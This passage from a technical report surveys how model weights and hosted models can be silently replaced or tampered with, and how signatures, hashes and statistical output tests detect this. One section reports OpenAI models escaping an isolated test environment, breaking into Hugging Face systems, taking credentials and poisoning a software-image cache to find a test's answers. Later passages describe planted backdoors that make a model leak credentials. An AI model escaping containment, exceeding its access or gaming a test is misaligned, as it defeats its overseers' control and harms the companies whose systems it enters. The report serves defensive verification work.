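- Other people had already made quantized copies, which run on ordinary computers. Those copies still contained the April model.

Outdated quantized copies are the hardest to detect. Their files match their own hashes, and a signature by the person who made them would still verify. Microsoft's model card invited the community to try converting the new weights, so updating each copy depended on its maker noticing the change. A customer could tell which version a copy came from only if its maker had recorded the parent model's commit or root hash.

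### Data that changed between the check and the use

A customer can also receive two different versions during a single download. Some model repositories contain Python code as well as weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, is supposed to run that code only if the user has explicitly agreed to trust it. The security company Zafran found that the library applied this rule to one copy of the data and then used another.

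1. The library sent a first request for the model's configuration and checked whether it called for custom code.
2. It sent a second request to download the model.
3. It loaded the downloaded files without repeating the check.

If someone changed the configuration between two requests, Hugging Face Diffusers ran code that the user had never agreed to. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The attack worked only on a first download, when the user had no stored copy.

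A gap of 0.3 seconds makes an attack on one chosen customer unlikely to succeed, but a popular repository has many customers. Suppose it receives 100,000 first downloads a day, spread evenly, or about 1.16 per second. At any moment, an average of 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 downloads are between the two requests. A single malicious change would then catch at least one customer with a probability of

- 1 − e^(−0.35) ≈ 29%

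Ten such changes would raise the probability to about 97%. Zafran also warned that someone could briefly change a popular repository and then change it back.

MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists it as CVE-2026-45804 and rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. The victim would have had little reason to suspect anything because, according to GitLab's advisory, the library still returned a fully working model. The repository's history would normally have contained the malicious commit, but a customer would have needed to know when to look, and a repository's owner can rewrite its history.

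The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.38.0, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no known attacks as of 27 November. Pinning both requests to one commit would have closed the 0.3-second gap, because a commit's contents can't change. It would not have fixed a related flaw, in which the check overlooked a file with a particular name. Another variant bypassed the check when the library loaded a copy already on the user's disk.

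This case put code at risk, but weights can change in the same kind of gap, which lasts longer when the files are large. Suppose a script fetches Heron's manifest from the main branch, verifies the signature, and then downloads the shards from the same branch. Downloading 140 GB of weights takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. If the publisher releases version 3 during that time, the script may end up with an old manifest and new shards.

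A script that hashes the shards after downloading them will report the mismatch, but one that compares the manifest only with the hashes the hub lists before the download will load the new shards unchecked. It is safer to look up the branch's current commit once, use that commit for every request, hash the downloaded files and load those same copies.

### Services that convert, store and fetch models

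Hugging Face offers a service that converts models from the pickle format to the safer Safetensors format. A bot then proposes the converted file to the repository's owner. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could compromise the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. The attacker could then impersonate the bot to propose changes to any repository on the site, and could alter the models that other people sent through the service.

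This was a demonstration, which The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* reported in February 2024. According to HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, owners had accepted the bot's conversions for some of the most downloaded models from Google and Microsoft. That is evidence that people trusted the bot, but there is no sign that anyone tampered with those models.

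Neither of the two records in such a case would have exposed altered weights. The repository had a hash of the original pickle file, but conversion always changes the hash. The proposal carried the bot's name, which would have been accurate but misleading. If the owner had accepted the file and then signed the repository, the signature would have covered the altered weights too.

A better check is for the owner to load both files in an isolated environment and compare the weights tensor by tensor. Conversion between these formats should leave every weight unchanged, so any difference is a reason to reject the conversion. Quantization changes the weights, but the owner can repeat it with the same tool and settings and compare the results, provided that the tool gives the same output each time.

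Weights are also at risk when a company uploads its own model to a cloud service. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. The software placed the files in a storage area with a predictable default name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker who created a storage area with that name first could have received the victim's model, replaced it, and run code on the machines that served it.

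The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Unit 42 saw no real attacks. Google added a random part to the name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April (The Hacker News, 2026). Because the flaw was in customer-side software, every notebook and automated job with an old version needed the update. In June, the flaw still had no CVE number, the public identifier that many companies use to track such problems.

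Hashing the model before the upload would not have revealed the replacement, which happened afterwards. The serving machine has to compare the files it receives with the manifest, and it has to get the manifest or the expected signer's identity through a separate channel.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer or server, had a vulnerability in how it handled integrity data. An Ollama manifest lists a SHA-256 digest, or hash, for each part of a model, and the program used the digest to decide where to store that part. Versions before 0.1.34 didn't check that the digest was 64 hexadecimal digits, so a malicious model registry could supply a file path instead and make the program write a file elsewhere on the server.

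Researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2024-37032, and showed that it could let an attacker run code on a server, and therefore also replace the models stored there. The developers fixed it in May 2024 by rejecting malformed digests.

A signature on the manifest would have helped only if the program had verified it before using any of the fields. Even then, the check would have passed if the customer accepted signatures from the attacker. Verification software therefore has to treat a manifest as untrusted input, and it should check the form of each field even after verifying the signature.

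### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and looked for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might host.

According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also found 14 users' login tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. This access might have allowed them to alter a published model.

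Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, stated that the company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about the company's own container images and software packages, stating that the company had verified them as clean. The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the model files.

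Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the basis for the company's conclusions.

1. The models had used another company's online sandbox as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it.
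2. From these logs, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It used an open-weight AI model to decipher most of the encrypted ones.
3. It matched the actions with its own platform's logs.
4. It concluded that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

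Agreement between the intruder's logs and the victim's is better evidence than either alone. OpenAI also investigated, and said that the security company CrowdStrike and others were helping to validate its account (OpenAI, 2026). The motive also suggests that the models did not change other people's weights, because they were trying to get answers to a test and changing the weights would not have helped.

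The intruder therefore probably changed no public models. But this conclusion relies on a reconstructed timeline of the intruder's actions, which includes only those Hugging Face could recover. Comparing the model files with earlier hashes would give more direct evidence, though what the comparison could detect depends on who keeps the hashes.

- Hugging Face could hash its stored files again and compare them with the pointers in each repository. This would expose a file that someone had replaced in storage without changing the pointer.
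- If an intruder had used a stolen token to upload new weights in the normal way, the pointer would have changed too, and that comparison would pass. The owner could find the change by reviewing the repository's recent commits. Hugging Face did advise users to review their account activity and replace their tokens.
- A publisher with its own signed manifest could detect both kinds of change without relying on anyone's logs.

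The third option is a strong practical reason to sign models. After a break-in at a hub, publishers with manifests can check their own models within minutes or hours, and so can their customers.

The models also came close to interfering with two release systems. At Hugging Face, they changed a private source repository and started an automated build, but the change never reached a release or a production system.

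The other attempt took place inside OpenAI. The models exploited a flaw in a cache of software images, so that requests for one trusted image could have returned content the models controlled. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other job had fetched or run the image. A job that requested the image by its hash should have rejected the substitute, but one that requested it by name would have had no basis for rejecting it.

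OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the cache software, and removed that software from the research environment. Hugging Face closed the two paths that had let the models run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

### Release systems that publish the wrong thing

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders placed malware on the server that built Orion, a program SolarWinds sold to companies and government agencies for managing their networks. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and it put the original back when the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, so the company's own signature helped spread the malicious code.

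About 18,000 customers received the affected updates, which SolarWinds released from March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, after intruders had entered its own network. Customers who checked the signature found it valid because SolarWinds had signed the updates after the backdoor was inserted. Inspecting the source code after the build would not have revealed the backdoor, because the original file was back in place.

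Building the program again from the same source on a separate machine and comparing the results could have exposed the change. SolarWinds later adopted parallel builds in separate environments for this purpose. It also replaced its signing certificate.

Publishers can seldom repeat a training run and get identical weights, since the order of calculations on GPUs can vary and small rounding differences build up. They can reproduce some of the later steps exactly. Modelwrap, for example, always produces the same image from the same commit. CoSAI's advice to sign early helps publishers detect changes made between training and release, because they can compare the hash of the released weights with the hash from the end of training. This comparison would not reveal tampering during the training run itself, since both hashes would describe the altered weights.

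In March 2026, attackers stole the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI models, through a compromised security scanner in the project's build system. They then uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the Python package collection. These versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI blocked the project within hours, and the maintainers replaced their credentials.

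PyPI calculates a package's hash from the file it receives, so the malicious files matched their listed hashes. A signature made automatically for anyone with valid publishing credentials would also have passed verification. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace the file for an existing version, so customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

A provenance record could have helped LiteLLM's customers more than a hash did. The attackers had bypassed the project's normal release process, so an installer that required a signed statement from that process would have rejected the packages. The same requirement wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the normal process built the malicious version. A model's provenance record is likewise only as trustworthy as the machines in the publisher's pipeline.

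### Replacements that nobody reports

These cases don't show how often anyone replaces weights improperly. Saraf and Balassiano counted thousands of projects that referred to reusable names, but each is only an opportunity for an attack. OffSeq gives a 0.3% chance that someone will exploit the Diffusers flaw within 30 days, but this is a statistical model's forecast and is weak evidence about past attacks. Researchers also tend to study large platforms, so flaws in small hubs and companies' private model stores are less likely to become public.

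Published cases also leave out many changes that a check caught. When a hash doesn't match, an engineer often assumes that the download failed and fetches the file again. If the second copy matches, the engineer has no reason to report the mismatch, even if the first copy came from a malicious mirror.

Changes that no check caught are even harder to count. The SolarWinds backdoor went undiscovered for about nine months, although it contacted outside servers and some of its targets had professional security teams. Replaced weights needn't contact a server or start a new program. They might only make a model give worse answers to certain questions, which users could easily mistake for the model's ordinary errors. A company that kept no hashes of the weights it ran can't later find out whether they changed.

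## Measurements of public repositories and hosted services

Researchers have counted how many models in public repositories carry a signature that could reveal that the weights were replaced. On hosted services, where outsiders have no files to hash, they have examined what providers disclose and tested whether the services' outputs are consistent with the advertised model.

### How many models carry a signature

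Hugging Face lets people sign individual commits. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) copied 63,182 model repositories in August 2022 and found signed commits in 132 of them (0.21%). Of the 199 organisations whose identity Hugging Face had verified, only two had a repository with a signed commit. Any member of an organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned.

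Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software. These are their figures for 2023:

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed | Valid share of the signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
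| PyPI (Python packages) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

About 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face were signed, and the site marked 296 of those as verified, or about one in 6,800 of all commits. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them. They also left out repositories with fewer than five commits, so the figures may not hold for models uploaded once and never changed.

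Docker Hub has a perfect score because its signing tool checks each signature as it creates it. Maven Central has by far the most signatures because it requires them. Publicized attacks seem to have had little effect on signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no discernible change on any of the registries after the SolarWinds attack.

On the three registries where signing was optional, a previously signed package was about 40 times as likely as average to have its next release signed. The first signature may not cause the later ones, since careful maintainers probably both start signing and keep doing it. Even so, a rule or a convenient tool would probably increase signing on a hub more than warnings would.

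A company with its own catalogue can sign everything in it, as NVIDIA has done since March 2025. The Hugging Face counts predate both NVIDIA's signing and the OMS format for signed manifests, so the share of signed models may have risen since.

### What a signed commit covers

Both Hugging Face counts are of signed commits, not signed manifests. A signed commit is tied to specific weights, because the signature covers the commit's hash, but in practice it is less useful to a customer than a signed manifest.

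- The signer usually vouches for one change. An engineer who corrects a typing error in README.md and signs the commit has probably not checked the shards. Schorlemmer and colleagues therefore treat a commit signature as evidence that a change is authentic, not that the whole model is.
- Signed and unsigned commits can alternate. If someone uploads new weights in an unsigned commit, the branch leads to those weights, and the signature on the older commit remains valid.
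- Many customers download files without the Git history, so they have no signed commit to check. They can look for the "verified" mark on Hugging Face's website, but then they are trusting the hub. A signed manifest can travel with the files, and a customer can check it on any machine.

Both Hugging Face studies would have counted a model as unsigned if its publisher distributed a signed manifest but never signed a commit. Even when a publisher signs every commit, its customers may still lack a convenient way to verify the model.

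### Weights that change under an unchanged name

Commit histories give only indirect evidence of how often publishers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, followed 904 models whose developers kept the training code on GitHub and the finished model on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to appear on Hugging Face. They compared the timing of commits, not the weights, so the average does not show how many commits replaced a model.

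One of their examples did involve weights. The developers of an Indonesian language model left its Hugging Face repository untouched from June to September 2020 while they changed the base model in the code and added a training script on GitHub. They then copied both configuration files and converted weight files to Hugging Face under the same name.

The evidence is clearer for hosted models, because some providers announce the changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the name `deepseek-chat`, which customers of DeepSeek's API have been able to request since May 2024. The model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a product that used the name for a year would have run on about six different models. A safety test that names only `deepseek-chat` could refer to any of these releases.

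DeepSeek published release notes, so customers who read them could have learned of model changes. Google and Anthropic also document that some of their model names are aliases that are later pointed to newer versions. Groq, a hosting company, has automatically sent requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. To find out how well outsiders could notice such changes, they examined nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

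One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The questions covered versioning, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety tests, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. The maximum was 37 points. For each score, the rater recorded the source, the date and the exact passage, which produced more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where every provider scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

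The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most with 23, and Meta had the fewest with 8. The separate counts are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
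| Publishes which dated version each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Dates in model names are common, but only five providers document that a dated version will stay fixed. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

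OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5 systems it called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but its API offers dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't state which of these versions the testers used, so an auditor with both the report and API access can't match a safety score to a version.

Anthropic is the one provider that names the version it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. The company documents fixed model identifiers and stated that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

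The provider chooses the model name that an API returns, much as the operator of a vLLM server chooses its version label. Customers cannot compare that name with the weights, so even a perfect report would leave the last row of the table at zero.

Replicate comes closest to a solution. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and return to the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall write that the evaluator can verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. This is true only if Replicate's servers run what the hash identifies, because a customer can't recompute the hash from a model's answers. The hashes do prevent accidental mix-ups, because a changed deployment gets a new identifier. The hosts' scores don't reflect this advantage, since six of the seven, including Replicate, got three points out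 of four.

Companies can also offer a model under the same name at different precisions or for different lengths of time. Together AI was the only host that disclosed how far it had quantized its models. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but AWS listed it for another 143 days.

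The study has some weaknesses. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but nobody independently scored the providers a second time, so another rater might have judged borderline cases differently. Abraham and Bucknall give the number of providers that document changes in behaviour by version as both three and four. Parts of Meta's API were open only to a waiting list. The zero in the last row is probably more reliable than the totals, since one working method at any provider would have disproved it. The zero concerns what providers disclose, and does not mean that any of them served a model it hadn't tested.

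Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to run new safety tests after a large shift in capability, update documents after a measurable drift in behaviour, and record any change to components such as system prompts or filters in a public log. Outsiders could check compliance with the first two rules by testing the model, but they would mostly have to trust the provider about the log.

### Comparing answers from two sources

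If the claimed model has open weights, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the host's. A language model's output is partly random, so even identical copies can give different answers to the same question, and the customer has to compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a two-sample test for this purpose.

1. Choose 10 prompts. Request 10 answers to each from the host, and generate 10 answers to each on the trusted copy with the same settings.
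2. Define the similarity of two answers as the share of character positions at which they agree.
3. For each prompt, calculate D = (average similarity between two host answers) + (average similarity between two local answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a host answer and a local answer). Then average D over the prompts.
4. Shuffle the labels "host" and "local" among the answers to each prompt, and calculate D again. Repeat this 500 times.
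5. Flag the host if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the labels carry no information, so the real D is similar to the shuffled ones. If the host runs another model, its answers resemble one another more than they resemble the local ones, and D is unusually large. By design, an honest host has a 5% chance of failing the test.

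A dishonest host can make the test much harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share q of them, a customer receives

- answers = (1 − q) × claimed model + q × substitute

Suppose the customer gives every answer a numerical score, and the average scores of the two models differ by δ. The host's average then differs from the honest one by only qδ. With n answers from each side, the random error in the comparison is about σ√(2/n), where σ is the usual spread of the scores. To catch the host 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, the difference has to be about 2.5 times the random error:

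- qδ ≥ 2.5 × σ × √(2/n), and therefore n ≥ 12.5 × (σ/δ)² / q²

The number of queries grows as one over the square of the substituted share. For two models whose scores differ by one standard deviation (δ = σ), the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of requests substituted | Answers needed from the host |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 25% | 200 |
| 10% | 1,250 |
| 5% | 5,000 |

The statistic D follows the same rule. It measures a squared difference, so it shrinks with q², but its random error shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n.

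A host that cheats sparingly has an advantage, because halving the share of requests served by a substituted model halves the host's savings but quadruples the number of queries needed to detect the substitution.

### Tests on real services

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues examined 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) offering Llama models and found that the answers from 11 were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. A failed test of this kind does not show what the host changed.

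*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once, to make it harder for a host to recognise. Sending the same prompt ten times is conspicuous, and a host that noticed could answer those requests with the genuine model.

1. Send 100 everyday prompts to the host, and generate 100 answers to each on the trusted copy.
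2. Score every answer by how far down the claimed model's list of likely next words each of its words stood. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
3. For each prompt, find where the host's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Check whether these numbers are spread evenly. If the host runs the claimed model, any rank is as likely as any other.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the older test, using 100 queries for each. They varied the substituted share from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range.

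| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Hidden instructions that disable safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

For two of the three models that Zhu and colleagues quantized to 8 bits, the rank-based test detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms. When they ran the genuine models on a different type of GPU, the rank-based test flagged 6–9% of the comparisons and the two-sample test 8–14%, although both should have stayed near 5%. They haven't tried their method against a host that knows how it works.

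In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, which resell access to proprietary models without disclosing its source. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested three popular ones, with eight models each, using a fingerprinting method that compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models.

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. Some results looked like cost-cutting. For example, two services sold GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two of the 11 mismatches instead pointed to a larger model from the same maker, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. This would not save a reseller money, so these may be errors in the method or in the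 reseller's routing.

To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest and three dishonest endpoints. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a dishonest one 5% of the time. For the two-sample test, these rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. The estimates rest on only three kinds of substitution, and a reseller could use models that are harder to tell apart.

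A service can match a model's fingerprint and still be much less accurate than the official API. The fingerprint test identified all three services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Their failure rates were nearly the same, which could reflect a shared supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

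Bruckner's method needs much less text because it uses one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model gives some numbers more often than others. In his tests, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. He asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages and used the frequencies of each model's answers as its fingerprint. The 326,000 answers cost about $34 in total.

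With the full set of questions, Bruckner could set a threshold at which 7.3% of honest claims failed and 7.3% of false ones passed. With about 120 one-word answers per check, both rates were 10.6%. These rates are good enough to choose endpoints for closer study but not to accuse anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full test would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 honest ones, so 60% of the flagged endpoints would be honest.

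Those error rates come from comparing one half of each model's answers with the other half. The method separated models less well when the reference came from another provider, as it normally would for a customer.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 pairs, the distance between the providers was above his cut-off, which 95% of pairs of different models exceed. A pair just above this cut-off is still closer than most pairs of different models, so he overstates the result when he writes that the 10 pairs differed more than two distinct models typically do. He lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations for the differences.

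**Allowing for honest differences.** Hosts choose their own settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates these choices. For each answer, they add up how surprising the claimed model finds each token, subtract the surprise it would expect, and divide by the usual spread:

- z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

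A different temperature shifts z for all the answers, but a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The test therefore chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the highest threshold from those runs.

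Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints for the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which they classified as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check. With 200 requests, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed in real answers from other models, which made up 10% of the total. The test caught at least 69% of the cheating in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Once they had adjusted the rank-based and two-sample tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, those tests caught none of the cheating on short answers.

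The results also fit the inverse-square rule, since a 5% share with 400 queries was about as detectable as a 10% share with 100 queries.

| Claimed model and length of answers | Substitute | 10% share, 100 queries | 5% share, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.88 | 0.88 |
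| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When its answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of the cheating, even when the substitute supplied 25% of the answers and the test used 400 requests. Moving customers back from version 3 of Heron, the imaginary medical model, to the faulty version 2 would be a substitution of this kind. A full rollback should be easier to notice because it would affect every answer, but Mei and colleagues did not test a share above 25%.

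### Quantization, configuration faults and substitution

A failed output test can have several causes, and they affect a provenance record differently.

| Cause | Does the publisher's manifest still describe the weights? | What output tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | No, the host needs a record for the quantized copy | Often a difference at 4 bits, seldom at 8 |
| Configuration fault or different settings | Yes, but the published test results may not apply | Sometimes a large difference |
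| Deliberate substitution | No, it describes another model | A difference, and sometimes a match with a particular other model |

Quantization is common and often legitimate, so the main question is whether the host discloses it. Mei and colleagues count several quantized versions as honest, so they designed their test to accept them. A customer who paid for full precision would need a different test, and the existing ones are weak at detecting 8-bit copies.

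Zhu and colleagues found a configuration fault by accident. The two-sample test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, although their own test rarely did. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the two-sample test's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

Other settings can also cause an endpoint to fail an audit. One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every request failed Mei and colleagues' test in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Qwen's developer penalizes repeated words on its own platform. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for the developer's endpoint rose to 27%.

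Deliberate substitution is the hardest to establish because it requires showing intent. A match with a particular cheaper model is better evidence than a difference from the advertised model alone, but a misrouted request could produce the same match. Before accusing a host, a customer should repeat the test on another day, correct for known formatting differences, and ask which precision and instructions the host uses. If the answers still match a cheaper model, the host should have to explain why.

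### Whether behaviour can identify a model

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance on open-weight models. Help Net Security quotes its main argument: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The companies advise customers to check a model's signature before testing it, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

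Help Net Security reported on two studies in which researchers planted backdoors in models. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, a particular trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, in the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve facts.

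Ordinary prompts never trigger such a backdoor, so the affected share q in the formula above is zero, and no number of queries is enough to detect it. A customer with the original publisher's manifest could detect either modification by comparing hashes. This would not help if the publisher had signed the backdoored weights, so signed models still need behavioural tests.

The argument is convincing for models that customers can download. Customers of a closed service have no file to hash, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets customers link its answers to a tested version of the model. Hardware attestation could provide that link, but only if the provider offers it and the measurements cover the weights. Until then, an imperfect output test is often the only test available.

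Outsiders can't run the rank-based test or API-TAIL on closed models, because both need a local copy of the claimed weights. Fingerprints need only a trusted source of answers, so a customer can check a reseller against the maker's own API. The maker itself is harder to check. A customer could record a fingerprint on the day of its own safety tests and repeat it every week, which might reveal a change but not what had changed. Bruckner has not yet measured how stable his fingerprints are over several months.

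Contracts may also limit outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict outside benchmarking. Of these, only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five forbid using their services to build competing products, a restriction that a provider could interpret broadly or narrowly. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and the press reported that benchmarking was one of the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal exemption for people who test models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight.
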